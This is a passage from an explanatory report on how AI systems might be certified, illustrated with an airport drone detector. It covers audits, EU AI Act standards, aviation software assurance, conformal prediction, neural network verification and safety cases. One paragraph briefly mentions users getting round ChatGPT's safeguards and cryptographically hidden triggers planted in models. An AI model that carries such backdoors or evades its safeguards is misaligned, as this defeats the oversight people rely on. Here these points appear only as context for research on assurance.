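Auditing a provider's process can cover things that tests of the AI system don't measure, such as whether the provider checks the data it buys. It can also add evidence about failures too rare to measure by testing.

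### Duties for everyone, thresholds for each sector

Bisconti and Galisai, of Sapienza University of Rome, would keep thresholds but put them in a separate profile for each sector. A general standard, which they call horizontal, would set duties and forms of evidence for all AI systems: analyse the hazards, document the data, test for robustness and keep logs. Each sector's profile would then add the metrics, operating conditions and limits. In their example, the general standard describes families of robustness tests, and a clinical profile refers to those tests and adds a minimum sensitivity and specificity for triage systems. A rail profile could use the same tests with different limits.

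The division lets laboratories reuse their tools and skills across sectors. The two authors recognise that it also creates a new risk that the sector authority and the digital technology authority will each assume the other is checking a particular control. Where nobody yet knows the right threshold, the authors suggest a staged release, in which the provider gradually gives more users access and watches for early signs of harm.

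Bisconti and Galisai also propose defining reproducibility as the stability of measured properties under controlled variation. A standard normally assumes that two laboratories following the same method will get consistent results, but many AI systems give different outputs for the same input. Engineers can often force identical outputs by fixing the random seeds, hardware and software versions, but the test then no longer resembles real use, where loads vary and updates arrive. Under the proposed definition, the tester takes a baseline measurement with everything fixed, varies the conditions in ways that reflect real operation, and reports how much the result changes.

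Suppose that the maker replays video of the same 1,000 drone flights three times, and the detector misses 9, 11 and 10 drones. The missed drones vary between runs because the software skips frames when the computer is busy. Each run still stays within the 12 misses that a 2% limit allows in a test of that size, so the property that matters is stable. If the detector then misses 17 on the cheaper computer that the airport plans to buy, that property is not stable. Replaying the same flights measures only variation in the software, so it cannot make up for having too few flights.

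In principle, all this makes process evidence easier to compare. Bisconti and Galisai expect standard templates to shorten assessments and make assessors more consistent, but they report no trial in which two auditors examined the same provider and reached the same verdict. Two competent auditors could easily disagree about what words such as "appropriate" and "proportionate" require.

### How a voluntary standard acquires legal force

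In the EU, the law states the results that providers must achieve, and standards describe ways to achieve them. The Commission first sends CEN and CENELEC, two European standards organisations, a request listing the legal provisions that need supporting standards. Experts from national delegations draft the text in JTC 21, the organisations' joint technical committee on AI. In the text, "shall" marks a requirement, "should" a recommendation and "may" a permission. An annex maps the clauses to articles of the law, and independent consultants appointed by the Commission check that mapping. The draft then goes to the national standards bodies for comment, a stage called the enquiry, and normally to a formal vote.

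A published standard takes legal effect only once it is cited in the EU's Official Journal. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the Commission submits a standard for citation after reviewing whether it accurately reflects the law. A provider that follows the cited standard is then presumed to conform with the provisions it covers. The provider must still comply with the law, but it no longer has to justify its own method in detail. It can instead choose not to follow the standard and prove compliance another way.

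Work on the standards has been slow. The European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026) records that CEN and CENELEC missed deadlines in April and August 2025. In October 2025 they decided on a shortcut, which *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) describes as exceptional and temporary. If the enquiry on a draft is positive, they skip the formal vote and leave the comments for the next version. A small group would also finish the most delayed drafts. According to the law firm CMS, several members of the technical committee warned that this could undermine consensus.

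When a standard consists largely of duties that somebody has to interpret, it matters a great deal who helps write it. In November 2026, the EU's Ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, addressed openness in *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026). The complainant had also questioned the Commission about the diversity of the experts in JTC 21, according to an earlier Ombudsman document.

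The first result is EN 18286, a standard on quality management systems for AI providers. The Commission cited it in the Official Journal on 14 October 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert, a service that tracks technology regulation. It was then the only harmonised standard under the AI Act, with the others still in development. Drafts on risk management and logging had gone to enquiry in May. A list by Portail Qualité, a Luxembourg government site, also includes unfinished standards on transparency, human oversight, cybersecurity and the evaluation of computer vision. The computer vision standard would matter most to the maker of a drone detector.

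The EU postponed its rules for high-risk systems partly because the standards were missing. Under the amending regulation, the Digital Omnibus on AI, the rules now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems in listed areas such as recruitment and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into products already covered by EU safety rules of their own. Providers therefore have a year to prepare for the first date, with a harmonised standard for their management system but none yet for the accuracy of their AI systems. The sector thresholds that Bisconti and Galisai rely on are also missing, since EN 18286 applies to every sector.

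### What an auditor can learn from EN 18286

The clauses below come from CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18286* (2025), the draft that went to enquiry in October 2025, because it is public and the published standard has to be bought. The final wording may differ. At least one sentence did change. The draft's scope covers the "improvement" of a quality management system, but the published scope, as reproduced in StandICT.eu's *Artificial intelligence*, omits that word.

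Suppose that the drone detector counts as high-risk and that an auditor visits its maker.

| Clause in the draft | Duty of the provider | What the auditor could find | What stays unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8.3 Design and development | Write requirements that are complete, unambiguous and possible to verify or validate | A stated limit on missed drones | Whether that limit suits this runway |
| 8.4 Verification and validation | Plan tests, with measures for accepting the results | The plan, the flight records and a result within the limit | Whether real intruders fly like the test pilots |
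| 9.2 Supply chain | Set criteria for suppliers and check what they deliver | Records of checks on purchased images | Faults that the checks missed |
| 9.4 Post-market monitoring | Collect and review experience from use | Airports' complaints and the maker's responses | Drones that nobody noticed |
| 9.5 Serious incidents | Report within 2, 10 or 15 days, depending on the incident | Two dates to compare | Incidents that the maker never recognised |

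Some of these checks are valuable. Under clause 8.3, an auditor can reject "the detector shall be robust" as a requirement because nobody could verify it. That check alone takes the maker further than NIST's list of characteristics does. Checking the reporting deadlines requires almost no judgment, so two auditors who compare the same dates should agree.

The clause on testing matters most to the airport. Test plans must include "methods and numerical limits, ranges or other suitable and verifiable measures" for accepting results. The draft therefore requires a pass/fail criterion, though not always a number, and lets the provider choose it. For example, a provider that sets a limit of "at most 10% missed" and measures 8% has met its own criterion.

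The maker is not completely free to choose the requirements, because they must reflect the measures identified in its risk analysis. If that analysis allows one miss in 50 and the test plan allows one in 10, the auditor can demand a correction because the two contradict each other. But if both allow one in 10, the documents are consistent, and the auditor would need knowledge of airports, or a sector profile, to object.

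The draft also defines quality more narrowly than a buyer might expect, as meeting the regulatory requirements. A note distinguishes this from ISO 9001, where quality includes customers' expectations. If the airport wants a lower miss rate than the law requires, it has to put that in the contract.

The presumption of conformity also does not cover the detector's performance. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) ties the standard especially to Article 17 of the AI Act, which requires providers of high-risk systems to have a quality management system. Accuracy and robustness fall under another article. Clause 4.4 of the draft lets a provider meet requirements like these through cited standards, official common specifications, other standards or its own solution. A provider that uses either of the last two options must justify its measures and supply objective evidence. Many providers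 will have to do this because so few standards have been cited.

For most of the high-risk uses listed in the AI Act, the provider checks its own management system and documents and can then declare conformity without an outside auditor. In the standard vocabulary, this is a declaration rather than a certification, however carefully the provider has followed EN 18286.

A company can already have its management of AI independently certified under ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard from 2023. Unlike EN 18286, the standard also suits organisations that only use AI, and it gives organisations more freedom to decide what their AI policy should achieve. The European draft's clauses on leadership, policy and objectives are openly adapted from ISO/IEC 42001, with the aim changed to compliance with the law, and its list of records to keep about faults and corrections is identical. But the Commission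 has not cited ISO/IEC 42001 under the AI Act, so a certificate brings no presumption of conformity. The airport can learn from the certificate that the maker manages its AI work in an orderly way, but it cannot learn the miss rate.

### The precedent in civil aviation

Defenders of process certification can point to the software that helps fly airliners. Testing cannot confirm a failure rate as low as one in a billion hours, so aviation authorities assess how rigorously the developers worked. The main guidance is DO-178C, published in 2011 by the American body RTCA and, as ED-12C, by its European counterpart EUROCAE.

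DO-178C assigns software to one of five levels according to the worst consequence of a failure. Software at level A, where a failure could cause a catastrophe, must satisfy 71 objectives. Level D, where the effect would be minor, has 26, and level E, where a failure would not affect safety, has none. The objectives cover planning, requirements, code, testing and the control of changes. Developers must be able to trace each requirement to the code that fulfils it and the tests that check it. At the higher levels, someone other than the author must do many of the checks.

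The amount of testing also rises with the level. At level C, the tests must run every statement in the code. At level A, they must also show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself. For example, if a warning sounds when the aircraft is low, is descending and has its wheels up, four tests are enough: one with all three conditions true, and three that each make a different condition false. A mistake in any one condition should then show up.

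None of this gives a failure rate. DO-178C cautions against reading a software level as a probability of failure, so "level A" describes the care taken and the evidence produced. Still, airliners have flown with software developed under DO-178C and its predecessors for decades, and fatal accidents caused by code that departed from its requirements are extremely rare. It is harder to establish how much the guidance contributed, because airliners also have backup systems, trained pilots and engineers with long experience of similar designs, and nobody has operated a comparison fleet with software developed without the guidance.

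The method is hard to apply to a trained model. A neural network's code mostly multiplies and adds, and processing a single photograph may run nearly all of it, so engineers can reach complete code coverage and still learn little about which drones the model will miss. The model's behaviour depends on the numbers it learned in training, and no engineer can trace a requirement to any one of them.

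In a concept paper, whose second issue appeared in 2024, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) sets out an approach it calls learning assurance, which moves much of the scrutiny from the code to the data and the training. An applicant defines the conditions in which the model will operate, derives data requirements from them, and shows that the data are complete and representative enough. The applicant also keeps the test data separate, documents the training and verifies the trained model. It verifies the model again after converting it to run on the aircraft's hardware, since the conversion can change the outputs. EASA also expects quantitative evidence of how well performance will carry over to new inputs.

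In November 2025, EASA opened a consultation on turning this approach into formal specifications for trustworthy AI. In a parallel industry effort, SAE International, an engineering association, and EUROCAE formed a joint group in 2019 to write a process standard for machine learning in aviation, numbered ARP6983 and ED-324. The group limited the first edition to models that finish learning before they enter service.

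Aviation is a weaker precedent for AI than it seems, because its long safety record comes from conventional software, whose requirements engineers can write down and trace. Learning assurance has no comparable record, and to adapt the method to machine learning, EASA had to add the kind of evidence that Nessler and colleagues ask for.

### When a sound process produces a poor system

A provider can follow every procedure and still sell a bad detector, a complaint Nessler and colleagues made about the draft AI Act. Aviation provides an example. Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people, after software repeatedly pushed the nose down because a single faulty sensor indicated that the nose was too high. The software met its specification, but the specification was dangerous, partly because the design relied on one sensor at a time. Checking the code against the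 specification could not fix that flaw.

Defenders of process certification can reply that the process in that case was unsound, since a proper hazard analysis would have caught the reliance on one sensor. That diagnosis is fair, but it is easier to make after the crash. If every bad outcome is taken as proof of a bad process, a buyer can't learn much from a certificate issued beforehand.

A better answer from supporters of process certification is that the draft of EN 18286 requires tests, limits, monitoring and corrective action, so a provider with a poor detector should find out and repair it. An airport cannot learn from a one-off test whether anyone will react when the detector starts to miss a new type of drone. This is a strong argument for a product that changes every few months. It is weaker for the first airport where the detector misses a drone, and it depends on the provider wanting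 to know about its failures.

An audit is weakest against a provider that deceives the auditor. The German firm TÜV Rheinland certified the quality system of Poly Implant Prothèse, a French company that sold breast implants, while the company was filling many of them with cheap industrial silicone. TÜV Rheinland visited the factory eight times between 1998 and 2008, always with notice, and did not examine the implants or the business records. In 2017, the EU's Court of Justice held that the law then in force did not generally require an auditor to examine products or business records, though an auditor had to act on signs that something was wrong.

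The EU changed its rules for medical devices in the same year. Auditors must now make unannounced visits to manufacturers at least once every five years and test samples of the product. The AI Act is less strict. If an outside body assesses a provider's quality system, it may run extra tests on the AI system during its periodic audits, but it does not have to.

Even a small test of this kind can expose a detector that performs far worse than its documentation claims. If an auditor arrived unannounced and flew 30 drones past the cameras, a detector that misses 20% of them would have only about a 0.1% chance of catching all 30. The test could not confirm a miss rate of 2% or less, because a detector that misses 5% would still catch all 30 drones 21% of the time.

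## The case for requiring a mathematical guarantee

Thirty test flights can expose a bad detector, and a thousand can put an upper bound on its likely miss rate, but each flight tests only one drone in one patch of sky. A mathematical guarantee also covers cases that nobody has tried, as long as its assumptions hold. Even a tiny image has too many variations to test. If each pixel in a ten-by-ten greyscale image of a distant drone can get one step brighter, get one step darker or stay the same, there are 3¹⁰⁰ possible images, or about 5 × 10⁴⁷. No laboratory could run them all through the detector, but for a small network, a computer can sometimes prove within seconds that none of them changes the detector's answer.

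Guarantees are most valuable when someone is looking for failures. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) points out that OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months before its release, yet users got round its safeguards within a day. It also cites research on cryptographically hard-to-find triggers that someone could plant in a model. A tester who finds no failure may have searched less well than the next attacker will. A proof that covers every input in a set holds for those inputs however skilled the attacker is.

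Advocates of a mathematical guarantee compare AI with bridges. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and a better theory of structures later brought the failure rate below 0.4% per decade. This is a good argument for understanding a system before relying on it, but a weaker one for requiring proof, because bridge engineers also depend on measured strengths of steel and generous safety margins.

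### A world model, a specification and a verifier

Dalrymple and colleagues, including the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, call their programme guaranteed safe AI. It has three components. A world model describes mathematically how the system's outputs affect its surroundings. A safety specification states which effects are acceptable. Assuming the world behaves as the model describes, a verifier then proves that the system meets the specification, or bounds the probability that it does.

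For the airport, the world model would have to describe how drones and gulls move, how light and fog affect the sensor's image, and how quickly controllers react to an alert. The specification might require the chance of a drone spending ten seconds near a runway without an alert to be below one in a million. Without a world model, the verifier could relate images to answers but could not draw any conclusion about aircraft.

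The programme allows many degrees of rigour. The paper grades world models from level 0, where no model exists, through level 3, where experts have fully audited the model, to level 5, where the specification holds in every possible world. Its scale for specifications runs from 0 to 7, and the top level would encode everything that people might want in every context. Engineers already write specifications for narrow tasks, such as keeping a robot from colliding with things. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that it is much harder to specify that a chatbot must never give harmful advice, because whether advice is harmful depends on many facts about the person who follows it.

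Dalrymple and colleagues respond to the objection that the world is too complicated to model accurately by arguing that a world model can include its own uncertainty. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a property proved over *n* steps holds in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. This guarantee can become weak over many steps. With a one-in-a-million chance of error per second, the lower bound is about 92% after a day and 7% after thirty days.

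They also argue that an AI system that could carry out complicated dangerous plans would show that sufficiently accurate world models are possible. But an auditor may not be able to read a model inside a powerful AI system, and they expect a trade-off between accuracy and interpretability when the model includes people. They propose letting the modelled people do anything within a stated range and verifying the system against everything in that range. At the airport, the model could allow a drone pilot any flight path below a maximum speed. This avoids having to predict what the pilot will do, but it may be impossible to verify a system that must cope with every path.

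A mathematical guarantee depends on assumptions about the world. Its supporters' best reply to this objection is that every safety method does, and that a world model at least makes the assumptions explicit. Andrew Dickson's *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) goes further, arguing that a proof concerns symbols, and that a strong guarantee about physical events also needs accurate, detailed data about the initial conditions, which nobody can collect for the threats that worry people most. Test flights have an advantage here because they expose the aircraft to real gulls and fog, whether or not anyone has modelled them correctly.

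Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency backed the idea with £59 million in a programme that Dalrymple led. Methods already in use offer much narrower guarantees, and some need no model of the world.

### Conformal prediction step by step

Conformal prediction replaces a model's single answer with a set of answers. *Conformal Prediction and Trustworthy AI* (Bellotti and Zhao, 2025) gives the example of a patient who has one of four diseases. An ordinary model outputs "B", while a conformal predictor outputs "B or D" at 95% confidence, so the doctor knows which further tests to order.

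The usual version works on top of a finished model. Let *a* be the share of errors that the user will accept.

1. Collect *n* new images with known answers, none of which the engineers used in training. These are the calibration set.
2. Give each image a score for how badly its true answer fits the model's output. A simple score is 1 minus the probability that the model assigned to the true answer.
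3. Sort the scores from lowest to highest and take the one at rank ⌈(n + 1)(1 − a)⌉, where the brackets mean rounding up. This score is the cut-off.
4. For each new image, output every answer whose score is no higher than the cut-off.

With 999 calibration images and *a* = 0.05, the rank is 1,000 × 0.95, or 950. If the 950th score is 0.83, the set includes every answer that the model gives a probability of at least 0.17. For an image that the model rates 55% drone, 40% gull and 5% aircraft, the output is "drone or gull".

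The guarantee needs only one assumption about the data, exchangeability, which means that every order of the 999 calibration images and the new one is equally likely. The new image's score is then equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the ranking. The set leaves out the true answer only if that score is among the 50 highest, which has a probability of 5%. Ties between scores can only raise the coverage, so it is at least 1 − a. The guarantee holds even if the model is poor or its probabilities are inaccurate.

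A bad model therefore gets the same coverage as a good one, but its sets are larger. If the detector can hardly distinguish drones from gulls, it will keep producing "drone or gull", which is correct but of little help to the control tower. Bellotti and Zhao note that users of conformal prediction compare methods by set size because the theory already fixes how often the sets are right. A certifier should set both a minimum coverage and a maximum set size.

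Calibration sets can also be too small. With fewer than 19 images, the formula for 95% coverage gives a rank beyond the end of the list, so the system can guarantee that coverage only by outputting every possible answer.

### The guarantee is an average

A detector can reach 95% coverage overall and still do badly on hard or rare cases. If its sets contain the true answer in 98% of easy cases, which make up nine tenths of the total, and in 68% of the hard tenth, overall coverage is 0.9 × 98% + 0.1 × 68% = 95%. The guarantee holds, but the detector fails in almost a third of the hard cases, where the airport needs it most. The problem is worse for rare answers. If fewer than one image in twenty contains a drone, a predictor could leave "drone" out of every set and still reach 95% coverage.

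Engineers can reduce this problem by calibrating each group separately. If 99 of the calibration images are hard cases, the cut-off for that group is the 95th of their 99 scores. The group then has its own 95% guarantee, but its sets are larger. The engineers have to name the groups in advance and find enough images for each. They cannot extend the guarantee to each individual image, because researchers have proved that, without further assumptions, no method can guarantee coverage for every possible input and still give useful sets.

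The 95% is also an average over calibration sets, but a certifier has only one. With 999 images, the long-run coverage from a given set usually lies between about 93.6% and 96.3%, and it is slightly below 95% nearly half the time. A certifier who wants to be 95% sure of at least 95% coverage should use the 961st score as the cut-off, by the same binomial reasoning as in a test of the miss rate.

### Coverage when conditions change

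Exchangeability fails when the images in use differ systematically from those in the calibration set. It also fails if the calibration images are 999 frames from a few flights, since they resemble each other more than they resemble images of the next intruder. Bellotti and Zhao advise developers to check coverage on real data even when the theory guarantees it, because coding errors can also make the coverage wrong. In one of the two experiments they report, measured coverage was slightly below the stated level.

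Ryan Tibshirani and colleagues measured a larger shortfall in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* (2019). They predicted the noise of aircraft wing sections from five measurements, aimed for 90% coverage, and deliberately drew the test cases from a different mix of inputs. Ordinary conformal prediction covered only about 82% of them. In *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability* (2023), Rina Foygel Barber and colleagues found a shortfall that arose naturally in electricity data recorded over time. Coverage was about 85% instead of 90%, and it returned to about 90% when they shuffled the records into random order, so changes in the data over time had evidently caused the loss.

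Tibshirani's group restored the coverage by weighting the calibration cases. If foggy images make up 5% of the calibration set and 20% of the images seen in use, each foggy score counts four times as much and the others count slightly less. The method needs a good estimate of these ratios, and it assumes that the right answer for a given image has not changed. It cannot correct for a new kind of drone that is absent from the calibration set. Barber's group gave recent cases more weight, which raised coverage on the electricity data to about 89%.

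Isaac Gibbs and Emmanuel Candès dropped the assumptions about the data in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift* (2021). Their method adjusts the error setting after each prediction, so that a miss makes the next prediction sets larger and a success makes them slightly smaller. Over a long enough run, the share of misses approaches the target however the data change. With a typical step size of 0.005 and a target of 5%, their bound keeps the share of misses within 1.9 percentage points of the target after 10,000 predictions. The guarantee is very weak after 1,000 predictions, when the bound allows a gap of 19 points.

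The main obstacle to using the method at the airport is that it needs the true answer after each prediction. A weather forecaster finds out the next day whether it rained, but if the airport's detector misses a drone and nobody else sees it, the method records a success and makes the next prediction sets smaller.

### Proofs about the network itself

Formal verification covers every input in a defined set, whereas conformal prediction guarantees an average. For image classifiers, the property to be verified is usually that no change to the image within a given radius alters its predicted class. With a radius of 2/255, for example, an image classified as "drone" must keep that label even if an attacker raises or lowers each colour value by up to 2 steps on the usual scale from 0 to 255.

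A common technique, bound propagation, pushes the whole set of inputs through the network at once. Consider a toy network with a single input *d*, the change in brightness, which lies between −1 and 1. It computes two intermediate values:

u = max(0, 1 + d) and v = max(0, d)

The score for "drone" exceeds the score for "gull" by 0.5 + u − v. If this difference is positive for every *d*, no permitted change in brightness alters the answer.

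Since *d* lies between −1 and 1, *u* lies between 0 and 2 and *v* between 0 and 1. These ranges guarantee only that the lead is at least 0.5 + 0 − 1, or −0.5, so the proof fails. The property is still true, because the calculation combined the lowest *u* with the highest *v*, and no single value of *d* produces both. A verifier can avoid this by splitting the problem into two cases. When *d* is at least 0, *u* is at least 1 and *v* is at most 1. When *d* is at most 0, *u* is at least 0 and *v* is 0. The lead is at least 0.5 in both cases, which proves the property.

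A method that stops after the first calculation is incomplete, meaning it may return "unknown" for a property that is true. Given enough time, a complete method keeps splitting until it finds a proof or a counterexample. This can take very long because 50 units that each need a split could produce 2⁵⁰ cases, about a million billion. The best tools avoid most of these cases by tracking how the values depend on each other, which gives tighter bounds before any splitting starts.

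### What the tools can prove

*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports the results of an annual competition between researchers' tools. The networks had between about 100 and 138 million parameters, the numbers learned in training. The winner, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track (94%), proving the property in 1,982 cases and finding a counterexample in 1,182. A deliberately simple tool without splitting solved 46%.

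The results vary widely with the task, as these four sets of problems show.

| Task | Parameters | Solved by the best tool |
|---|---|---|
| Advice to pilots on avoiding a collision | 13,000 | 186 of 186 |
| Remaining life of aircraft components | 60,000 to 262,000 | 62 of 62 |
| Indoor objects seen by a moving camera | 466,000 to 7.4 million | 99 of 100 |
| Small photographs in 100 classes | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 160 of 200 |

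A solved problem is useful to a certifier only if the property proved matters. In the collision-avoidance task, the five inputs are quantities such as the distance to the other aircraft, so a region of inputs corresponds to a real situation and a proof can cover all of it. In the moving-camera task, the permitted movements are as small as a hundredth of a millimetre, which is less than a camera on an airport mast moves in any breeze. The largest network had only 18 problems, and some of these involved changing a single pixel.

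The task closest to drone detection uses a simplified version of the object detector YOLOv2 with a much smaller network. Its images are 52 by 52 pixels, so a drone a kilometre away might fill less than one pixel.

The solved rates also don't measure how many images are safe from tampering. The photograph task excludes images that a simple method could verify, and another task deliberately includes problems on which α,β-CROWN had already run out of time. Figures for the six networks used in that second task are more useful to a certifier. Their developers trained them to withstand small changes, then tried to verify each network on 10,000 test images, for up to 1,000 seconds per image.

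One network sorted small photographs into ten classes with 83.5% accuracy. For 66% of the photographs, the verifier α,β-CROWN could prove that the network's correct answer would not change if each pixel changed by up to 2/255 of its range. For a network trained to withstand changes of up to 8/255, the corresponding figures were 57% and 35%. Ordinary networks exceed 95% accuracy on these photographs, so developers currently give up a lot of accuracy to get provable robustness. An airport would have to decide whether protection against altered pixels is worth missing more real drones.

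A comparison between two networks can also be undecided when the tool runs out of time. It proved a wider version of the first network robust on only 60% of the images but timed out on another 14%, so the true figure could be anywhere from 60% to 75%. The narrower network's true figure is between 66% and 73%, so either network could be more robust.

The tools are software and can contain bugs. The organisers counted 94 incorrect results or missing counterexamples for the tool in fourth place, and one for the winner. They may have missed some errors, because they accepted a claim of proof unless another tool produced a valid counterexample. In the longer term, Ladner and colleagues want tools to output proofs that a separate program could check. This would be a major improvement for certification, because the certifier could trust a small checker instead of a large, fast-changing verifier.

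Rounding causes a subtler problem, because many verification methods reason about exact numbers, while a computer rounds after each operation, and different hardware may round differently. Near the boundary between two answers, the deployed network may give "gull" where exact arithmetic would give "drone". The competition's organisers fixed one software version for checking counterexamples, which makes their rulings repeatable, but a certifier would need a proof that allows for rounding on the airport's own computer.

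### Randomised smoothing

For networks too large to verify in this way, engineers can use a probabilistic method. Jeremy Cohen, Elan Rosenfeld and Zico Kolter set out the standard version in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019). The system adds random noise to many copies of an image, classifies each copy and outputs the most common answer. The method uses only the network's outputs, so it works regardless of the network's size or internal structure.

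The guarantee comes from the overlap between two clouds of noisy images. If an attacker changes the image slightly, the new cloud overlaps heavily with the old one, and the vote cannot change by much. Let *p* be the share of the vote for the leading answer and σ the standard deviation of the noise. The answer then stays the same for every change of total size less than

R = σ Φ⁻¹(p)

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. Size here means the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all the colour values, on a scale from 0 to 1. Nobody can compute *p* exactly, so the system estimates it by sampling. If 99,000 of 100,000 noisy copies come out as "drone", *p* is at least 0.989 with 99.9% confidence, and with σ = 0.25 the radius is about 0.57.

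Cohen and colleagues reached 49% certified accuracy at a radius of 0.5 on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. Nicholas Carlini and colleagues raised this to 71% in *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!* (2023) by using a second model to remove the noise before classification. The photographs are realistic in size, but the radius is small. A standard ImageNet input has about 150,000 colour values, and a change of 0.5 spread evenly over them alters each by a third of a step on a 255-step scale. The same change concentrated on one colour value of one pixel covers half the scale.

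The airport would also have to run the smoothed system, which processes many noisy copies of each image, because the guarantee does not apply to the original network. This takes a lot of computation on live video. Each certificate also has a small chance of being wrong because it relies on sampling, and the user can set that chance in advance.

### What a standard adds

ISO/IEC 24029-2, published in 2023, covers formal proofs of robustness for neural networks. It provides a methodology for selecting, applying and managing formal methods, according to the scope statement in *prEN ISO/IEC 24029-2*, CEN/CENELEC's draft for its European adoption. Users define a bounded set of inputs and state a property over it. The property might be stability, which means the answer stays the same throughout the set, or sensitivity, which concerns how far the output can move.

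The methodology gives auditors a common vocabulary and a reason to reject a claim of "formally verified" that doesn't specify a set of inputs and a property. Someone who knows the application must still choose the radius, which determines how large an input change the proof covers. A maker could follow the methodology and still prove stability only for changes far too small to matter on a runway.

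The auditor also has to judge the proof as evidence. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) lists what to look for, including a sound proof, a qualified tool and a match between the verified model and the system in use. The maker can easily lose this match by compressing the network after verification to run it on a cheaper computer, and the old proof then no longer applies to the product.

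### Proofs about the code around the model

A drone detector contains a lot of ordinary software, including programs that decode the camera's images, pass them to the learned model, and sound the alarm. Proofs about this code are separate from proofs about the model, and they have recently become far easier to produce.

Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project in which Anthropic and Theorem, a formal methods company, used the language model Claude to prove security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. They also found bugs that had gone unnoticed for years. The libraries come from OSS-Fuzz, a Google service that tries to crash programs by feeding them huge numbers of generated inputs. The proofs run to 180 million lines, according to Smith's *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs to Verify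 123 Open Source* (2026). By comparison, the proof for seL4, a small operating system kernel, took human experts about 20 person-years.

OSS-Fuzz may test a library on billions of files, while a proof can cover every file up to a size limit. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), Claude proved that 239 test programs that call the libraries exit normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed assertion, for all inputs under 64 MB. The proofs apply to a mathematical model of Linux on a RISC-V processor.

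If the airport's image decoder had such a proof, no malformed image within the limit could crash it or corrupt its memory, as long as the real computer matched the model and the detector called the library in the way the proof covers. That would block a common way to attack the system. But the proof would not show that the decoder produces the right picture, so a decoder that turned every image upside down could pass. It also would not show whether the network recognises a drone.

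Many computers use x86 processors, whose instructions are harder to model than RISC-V's. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) reports a machine-checked proof that covers a complete Linux process running an x86 program. As in Anthropic's project, the proof is about the compiled program, so users need not trust the compiler. Zellic has a commercial interest because it sells security reviews, but anyone with the right software can check a published proof.

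Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, explains that it matters little if a language model makes things up when writing a proof, because a small proof checker rejects every invalid proof and the model has to try again. The same approach works for very large mathematical proofs. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) reports that Claude, working largely on its own, wrote the first complete computer-checked proof of that theorem in 11 days. The proof has 13 million lines and includes 29,500 intermediate theorems.

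These results strengthen one part of the programme proposed by Dalrymple and colleagues, who expected progress in automated theorem proving to make verifiers more practical. World models and specifications have not benefited in the same way. The checker establishes that a proof is valid, but people must still judge whether it proves the statement they need. In *The proof is in the spec*, Tolmach and Klaus (2026) argue that the bottleneck has moved to writing specifications and choosing assumptions. They work for a verification company and so have an interest in selling that expertise, but Keles (2026), a user of verified software, reaches a similar view in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*. Keles is optimistic about the technique but gains little confidence from hearing that a system is "formally verified", because such systems can still have bugs and people use the phrase to mean many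 different things.

*Accountable partial understanding* (2026) treats the limits of a proof as part of its value, since an outsider can inspect them. This is a fair argument for guarantees, because a proof has to state its property and its model, while a test report can easily leave out conditions that no test flight covered. These stated limits help a buyer such as an airport only if the certificate lists the assumptions next to the guarantee, in a form the airport can compare with its own cameras, weather and computers.

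| Guarantee | Assumptions | What breaks it |
|---|---|---|
| Conformal prediction: sets contain the true answer at least 95% of the time on average | Calibration cases and new cases are exchangeable | New weather, new drones, or calibration frames from only a few flights |
| Network verification: no change within a stated radius alters the answer | The verifier is sound, and the verified network matches the deployed one, including its rounding | Larger changes, a retrained or compressed network, or a bug in the verifier |
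| Randomised smoothing: the majority answer survives every change below a computed size | The system adds the stated noise and takes enough samples | Larger changes, use of the network without smoothing, or an unlucky sample |
| Software proof: the program never crashes on inputs up to a stated size | The model of the processor and operating system is accurate, and the program runs as specified | Larger inputs, different hardware, or a fault that the property leaves out |
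| Guaranteed safe AI: harm stays below a stated probability | The world model covers all relevant effects, and the specification captures the harm | An event outside the model, or a harm that nobody specified |

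## The case for certifying a structured argument

Even a valid proof cannot establish its own assumptions. Someone has to find evidence for them elsewhere, perhaps in test flights or maintenance records, and explain why the proof and the evidence together justify using this detector at this airport. An assurance case puts that explanation in writing by stating a claim about a system, presenting the evidence and explaining how the evidence supports the claim. If the claim is about safety, engineers usually call the document a safety case.

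Some industries have relied on safety cases for decades. After a fire on the Piper Alpha oil platform killed 167 people in 1988, a public inquiry recommended that the operator of every British offshore installation submit a safety case to the regulator. The government made this compulsory in 1992.

Supporters argue that no fixed list of metrics can settle whether a system is good enough for a particular use. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a model that reads speed signs. Mistaking a 40 mph sign for 30 makes the car slow down, while mistaking it for 70 could kill someone, yet an accuracy score counts each as one error. A standard could give the second error more weight, but the right weight depends on the road, the car's other sensors and whether a person is ready to brake. Similarly,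 an airport can tolerate more misses from its cameras if radar covers the same sky.

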